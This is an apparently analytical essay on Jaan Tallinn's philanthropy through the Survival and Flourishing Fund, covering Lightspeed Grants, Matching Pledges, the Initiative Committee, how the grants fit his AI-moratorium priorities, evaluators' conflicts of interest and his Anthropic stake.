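Habryka, who had been making grants for more than five years, argued that slow decisions do more damage than they seem to. A group that waits months for an answer can't hire or plan, and small experiments become hardly worth the trouble. Donors add to the delay by waiting to see whether someone else will pay first, which he called "donor-chicken". He described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of SFF and a way to create competition in distributing Tallinn's money. Lightspeed used the same general approach to allocation as SFF, but evaluators who backed the same project split its cost, so none of them gained by leaving it for a colleague to fund.

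Lightspeed Grants roughly met its main deadline. Habryka had promised answers around the start of August, and at least some decisions went out on 8 August, a month after applications closed. One applicant heard nothing for months because the email had bounced. The programme did worse on urgent grants. On 29 July Lightcone told the more than 200 people who had asked to be considered for both an urgent grant and the full round that it was no longer making urgent grants, and that any money would come through the full round. Applications had closed 23 days earlier, so anyone in that group who was still waiting had not received a decision within 14 days.

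Lightspeed ended up recommending $9.62 million, nearly twice its original budget and slightly more than the $9.16 million that SFF's own panel recommended in the second half of 2023. The money went to more than ninety recipients, about two thirds of whom were down for less than $100,000. The largest amounts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list were:

| Recipient | Lightspeed recommendation |
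|---|---|
| Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group | $493,000 |
| FAR AI | $473,000 |
| Schnabel AI Safety Litigation | $404,000 |
| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities | $402,000 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience | $340,000 |
| Campos Safer AI Project | $326,000 |
| Legal Priorities Project | $303,000 |

Some of the $9.62 million was not extra money. Lightspeed recommended $298,000 for SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but Speculators had already advanced it $885,000, so the recommendation added nothing. Lightspeed and SFF also didn't compete very directly, because Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF's panel then took them into account so that nobody received too much. This was sensible, but it makes it hard to tell which panel would have chosen better alone. SFF's list still gives no purpose for dozens of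 the Lightspeed grants.

No comparable round followed, and the reason is unclear. Most plausibly, Lightspeed didn't bring in enough new donors. Habryka had planned to look for them as public concern about AI rose quickly in 2023, but every Lightspeed grant on SFF's list appears under Tallinn's name. If most of the money came from Tallinn, who already had one evaluation system, a second one duplicated work for fairly similar applicants. The short application form and the help for individuals were probably still worth keeping, but SFF has adopted neither.

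### The Initiative Committee

The Initiative Committee, which takes no applications, began making grants in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advised anyone with a proposal to keep applying through its ordinary rounds and Speculation Grants.

The committee can approach people who would never apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The committee's 2024 grants, as listed by SFF, included $700,000 for an AI safety project at the media company HitRecord, $500,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and $400,000 for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford. The committee also gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that handles export controls.

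Some of the committee's money went to organisations the panel had also judged that year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, got $522,000 through the 2024 round and $700,000 from the committee. There may be good reasons for such additions, but outsiders can't check them against the panel's reasoning, and a group the committee overlooks has no way to ask for its attention. Of the parts of the method a donor might copy, this one depends most on trusting a few people.

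### Matching Pledges

Since 2025 applicants have been able to take part of an SFF grant as a Matching Pledge, which pays out only as other donors give. The applicant chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar, and a deadline. The amount to raise is

outside donations needed = pledge ÷ matching rate

| 2025 recipient | Pledge | Rate | Needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
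| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | 0.25x | $2,784,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | 0.25x | $2,000,000 |
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 1x | $1,392,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3x | $90,000 |

The 29 pledges in the 2025 announcement total $8.83 million, and the recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim all of it. SFF's later list shows Lightcone's pledge as $650,000, apparently because it includes a $150,000 Speculation Grant. At the same rate of $4 raised for every $1 pledged, Lightcone would have to raise $2.6 million to claim that amount.

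A low matching rate improves a charity's chances in the round, even though it looks like a bad deal for the charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the software first calculates what each applicant would get without matching and how much good that money would do. It then adds the outside donations that the pledge is expected to bring in. If the grant alone is worth 10 and the grant with those donations is worth 15, the software multiplies the Recommenders' curves for that applicant by 1.5. A lower rate means more outside money per dollar from Tallinn, so the boost is larger.

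Under a matching pledge, the charity's funding is uncertain and delayed. It can claim only after the end of each quarter, with copies of its receipts, and the minimum payment is $10,000. At a rate of 0.25x, it needs $40,000 of donations in a quarter to receive anything. PIBBSS's $1,014,000 grant included $994,000 in matching funds, which depended on its fundraising.

### New money or moved money

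Matching is supposed to attract donors and make charities less dependent on Tallinn. It can do that only if somebody gives who otherwise wouldn't have, but SFF's rules don't require this. A donation counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or has never heard of the pledge, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. A charity may choose to exclude its regular donors.

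A charity that raises $2 million in an ordinary year could therefore choose 0.25x, collect the boost, and claim $500,000 without finding any new supporters. SFF says its calculation allows for the chance that a charity won't claim its whole pledge, but doesn't mention deducting donations that would have come anyway. The system probably gives established fundraisers too much credit as a result.

The matching condition seems to be real. During MIRI's campaign in late 2025, someone who works part-time for SFF said that unclaimed money goes back to Tallinn, and guessed that MIRI would have received somewhat less, but not much less, if it hadn't asked for a match. If so, a donor who cares about MIRI in particular can bring in Tallinn's money by giving, provided that MIRI wouldn't have reached the limit anyway. The case is weaker for a donor who cares about AI safety as a whole, because Tallinn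 can spend the returned money on another charity next year, and the donor might otherwise have given to one of the other 28 recipients' campaigns.

The best evidence would be each charity's donations before and after its pledge, with the names of new donors, but no such records are public. The last of the 2025 deadlines passed on 30 September 2026, but SFF's list still gives the pledged amounts without showing which ones the charities claimed. Shortly before MIRI's deadline, a reader following its campaign thought MIRI was not close to the roughly $1.6 million it needed, which suggests that not every pledge was a formality.

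The 2026 pledges should be harder to claim, because donations from a round's own funders don't count and Moskovitz is now one of them. If SFF applies the rule as written, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, will have to claim its $1.4 million pledge without counting donations from either of the round's two funders.

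## Checking the grants: stated priorities and actual recipients

Tallinn's published priorities can influence a grant at three points. Speculators weigh them when deciding whom to admit to a round, Recommenders treat them as a guide, and Tallinn can apply them when deciding how far to trust each Recommender. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that its evaluators are free to support work outside his priority areas and sometimes will.

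### What Tallinn wants

Tallinn wants governments to restrict the development of more powerful AI. Roughly, his proposals include certifying data centres to show which can train large models, limiting how fast training goes, setting up committees that could veto a particular training run before it starts, and creating a global off-switch to shut the hardware down in an emergency. The veto committees look like the weakest of these for now, because outsiders have few ways to make an AI company accept a refusal.

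In December 2026 Tallinn went further and called for a moratorium on training new AI models. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC he expects "extinction in the next few years" if humans don't keep AI under control. He argued that AI now helps to build more AI, so its abilities grow exponentially, and said "that process needs to stop". According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), the moratorium would let people keep using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps more cautiously.

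A moratorium would stop training that a speed limit would allow, so it goes further than at least one of his earlier proposals. He had already supported a similar idea in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful models.

### Where the money went

The table groups some of the largest recipients by kind of work, with amounts in millions of dollars. It counts only Tallinn's own money on SFF's list from 2020 to 2026, including Matching Pledges and the Initiative Committee's grants but not Lightspeed.

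| Kind of work | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Technical research | FAR AI 5.5; Mila 4.0; Center on Long-Term Risk 3.0; Topos Institute 3.0; Alignment Research Center 2.4; Redwood Research 2.4 |
| Evaluation of AI models | METR 6.2; Palisade Research 2.6; Apollo Research 0.9 |
| Policy and advocacy | Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund 8.0; Centre for Long-Term Resilience 5.6; AI Futures Project 3.8; Centre for the Governance of AI 2.5; MIRI 2.5; AI Policy Institute 2.1 |
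| Community infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure, including LessWrong 9.1; Long-Term Future Fund 2.8; CFAR 1.7 |
| Biosecurity and disaster planning | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters 3.0; SecureDNA 2.5; SecureBio 1.6 |

Some of these labels are rough. The Center for AI Safety does research as well as advocacy, and MIRI spent most of its history on mathematical research before it turned to campaigning for an international halt. METR's figure includes $3.2 million from early 2023, when it was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center.

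Tallinn's money is spread across many recipients. Lightcone, the largest, got about 5 per cent of the roughly $177 million listed under his name. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports about $150 million for more than 300 projects, an average of about half a million dollars each.

The grants have shifted towards policy. In the second half of 2020, Tallinn's two largest grants were $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $543,000 to MIRI, both research groups in Berkeley. In 2024 the largest grant in the main round was $1.6 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying organisation. In 2025 three of the top six recipients worked mainly on public opinion or policy.

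| 2025 recipient | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development | $2,035,000 | $1,530,000 from the Main Track |
| AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation | $1,635,000 | $958,000 from the Main Track |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,500,000 | $1,423,000 from the Main Track |
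| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $1,245,000 from the Main Track |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $477,000 from the Main Track |

Together these six received 27 per cent of the round.

### How well the grants fit

The subjects of the grants match the stated priorities well. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity. Less than $3 million, around 8 per cent, went to everything else, including some work on other global catastrophes.

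Several grants also match Tallinn's specific proposals. One went to the AI Futures Project, best known for a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, the process Tallinn told the BBC should stop. A speed limit or an off-switch would be easier to enforce if chips could report or restrict their own use. Tallinn gave about $2.7 million to the 2024 round on chip security, and the Initiative Committee added about $0.9 million for prototypes of the same technology.

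Groups that exist mainly to demand a pause have received much less. SFF's list shows no grant to PauseAI, an international protest and lobbying group, before 2026. That year Tallinn gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global and $38,000 to its German branch, together about 3 per cent of his part of the Main Round. MIRI, which had received so much the year before, got nothing for its own work, only money as fiscal sponsor for two other projects.

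SFF's grants probably differ from Tallinn's stated priorities because he lets other people choose them, and not all of those people share his view of what governments should do. The grants are therefore a poor guide to his political programme, and they don't show that he is insincere about a moratorium. Much of the work on chips, evaluation and policy would help a country that signed one to check that its rivals were complying.

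Some Recommenders have supported causes far from AI. In 2022 Pronatalist.org, which campaigns for higher birth rates, got $482,000. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, has received about $830,000 over four rounds. In 2026 Pronomos Capital got $250,000 for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions. Tallinn could have cut these grants, so he has presumably decided to tolerate them.

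A single track can also determine how much a whole field receives. The Main Track supplied $2.18 million of the $2.25 million that SecureBio and SecureDNA received in 2025. If the track's six members had cared less about engineered pandemics, biosecurity would have received almost nothing in the round, even though Tallinn's cause covers all existential risks.

### The 2026 rounds

The 2026 Main Round had one panel but two Funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose money went to noticeably different recipients. Amounts are in millions of dollars and include pledges.

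| Recipient | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 2.20 | – |
| AI Futures Project | 1.31 | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 1.08 | 0.003 |
| PauseAI Global | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Palisade Research | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 0.67 | 3.01 |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on reversing ageing | 0.19 | 1.17 |

Part of the difference may come from how the two Funders split the cost of projects they both liked. Even so, Moskovitz's large grants for longevity suggest that the two gave weight to different Recommenders. Tallinn's largest grant, $2.73 million, went to Oath Technologies. SFF's list describes the purpose of this grant, like that of most others, only as "general support", which makes it hard for an outsider to compare grants with priorities.

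The Survival and Flourishing Fund's theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement are meant for work that earlier rounds might not have supported. The fund connects each theme to AI. AI could speed up clean energy or increase demand for power. The way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems later treat other sentient beings. Humans who can enhance their intelligence may have a better chance of keeping pace with machines. But the rounds are also open to projects with no connection to AI. The animal welfare argument in particular depends on several uncertain steps.

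Recommenders had already backed work that fits the self-enhancement theme. They supported a Harvard team working on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, with $700,000 in 2023, and the fertility company Ovelle Bio in 2025. The organisers have in effect created a programme for work that individual recommenders used to fund as a side interest.

SFF planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on each theme, all of it from Tallinn, and to announce the results by the end of November 2026. By the middle of that month it had published results only for the Main Round. If the theme rounds stay within their estimates, they will make up 15 to 26 per cent of Tallinn's giving through SFF's 2026 rounds. That would be a bigger departure from his main cause than anything the Recommenders did in 2025.

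### Results without follow-up

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't generally track its grantees. It describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. A donor using this approach shouldn't worry much about any single disappointing grant, but still needs to know whether the successes are happening and whether the Recommenders who predicted them deserve more influence next time.

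Repeat applications fill part of the gap. The AI Futures Project got $505,000 in 2024, published its widely read *AI 2027* scenario the next spring, and got four times as much in 2025. The panel could read the scenario itself, so a formal report would have added little.

This works less well for groups whose results are hard to see. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters received $1,159,000 in early 2023, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. Its work may have disappointed people, or the new Recommenders may have cared less about famine after a nuclear war. Outsiders can't tell which, and a future panel would have to work it out again. A short public note from each large grantee after a year would take little work and give later Recommenders a starting point.

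### Evaluators with ties to applicants

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, both sat on the Main Track in 2025, when MIRI received $1,607,000. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track. The amounts are consistent with the two having recused themselves but don't prove it, since the other four members might have given MIRI little anyway. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave MIRI nothing, so its grant was due to strong support on the Freedom Track.

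That track's three members were Nell Watson, Mowshowitz and someone who chose to remain anonymous. Outsiders can't check whether the anonymous member, one of the three people behind MIRI's largest source of money, had a connection to MIRI. Anonymity usefully lets Recommenders be frank about people they know, but it also removes the simplest safeguard against favouritism.

The Main Track recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, and MIRI, as fiscal sponsor, was to receive half of the programme's money. A recusal rule that covered only a Recommender's own employer would not cover this arrangement.

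People who built or run the system have also benefited. In early 2021 Tallinn gave $898,000 to support Critch's research at Berkeley. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, is the largest recipient. In 2024 the Initiative Committee gave Mowshowitz $200,000 as an "unconditional gift", and he served as a Recommender that year and the next. The gift evidently didn't stop him from criticising SFF at length in public, but a donor copying this method should probably avoid making gifts to evaluators.

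Tallinn himself is a board member of the Center for AI Safety, according to Estonian World. The center and its Action Fund together received about $5.1 million of his money in 2024, more than any other recipient, with $2.8 million coming through the panel and $2.3 million through the Initiative Committee. The panel recommended about $1.1 million for the two in 2025 and about half a million in 2026, so his board seat doesn't seem to guarantee generous funding.

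Tallinn has also known some of the recommenders for years. Nathan Labenz, another Main Track Recommender in 2025, interviewed him on stage in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* and said that they had met eight years earlier.

SFF can reasonably answer that, in such a small field, people with no connections would often know little about it. It also publishes most Recommenders' names and the amount each track gave, which lets outsiders raise these questions. It could go further by marking every grant from which a Recommender stepped aside, as it already marks grants that a Recommender disowns.

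### Depending on one donor

Until 2026, a group that lost favour with SFF's panel had few similar funders to turn to. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn called SFF's money "ridiculously contested" and presented an experiment to help applicants raise funds more widely. SFF also publishes a list, for other donors, of grants its panel would have made with a larger budget, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

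Matching worked well for MIRI, which claimed its whole pledge despite doubts during the campaign. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), small donors gave $1.8 million in its first fundraiser for six years, and SFF added $1.6 million. Together these made up 57 per cent of the $6 million goal. Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

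MIRI no longer depends on Tallinn, but about 60 per cent of the $16.3 million came from one other person. Similarly, the addition of Moskovitz as a second Funder in the Main Round made the funding of SFF's recipients more secure but left them dependent on large donors. Either Moskovitz or the process also selected a narrower group for his money than for Tallinn's. Of about 115 entries on the 2026 list, around 45 show money from Tallinn alone, including those for METR and the AI Futures Project.

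### The Anthropic stake

Tallinn owns a large and valuable stake in Anthropic while funding groups that test, grade or criticise AI companies. Besides grants to METR and Palisade, the 2025 round included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which scores companies on safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps AI workers raise concerns. Such groups might hesitate to criticise a company that makes their donor money. Even if they don't hesitate, their favourable findings about Anthropic will be less convincing.

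Dina notes that some critics dismiss industry insiders' calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. A moratorium like the one Tallinn proposes would let Anthropic keep selling its current models while preventing newcomers from training better ones.

His recent statements don't fit that suspicion very well. In the BBC interview he praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Investors value the company largely for what it might build later, so a long halt to training would probably cost him a lot of money. The S-process gives some further protection because Recommenders assess the applicants, but Tallinn picks the Recommenders and makes the final decisions.

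Tallinn has defended holding such investments by arguing that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. AI shares do best in that situation, so they work as a kind of insurance. The argument is sound only if his giving rises with his wealth. His part of SFF's rounds didn't grow between 2025 and 2026, but Anthropic went public only after the 2026 Main Round had closed, and he may have found the shares hard to sell before then.

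The insurance argument also omits the effects of the original investment. Tallinn was well known for worrying about AI, so his backing gave Anthropic credibility as well as money, and that may have helped it recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away. If Anthropic then sped up the AI race, some of Tallinn's grants are going toward reducing a danger that his investment increased.
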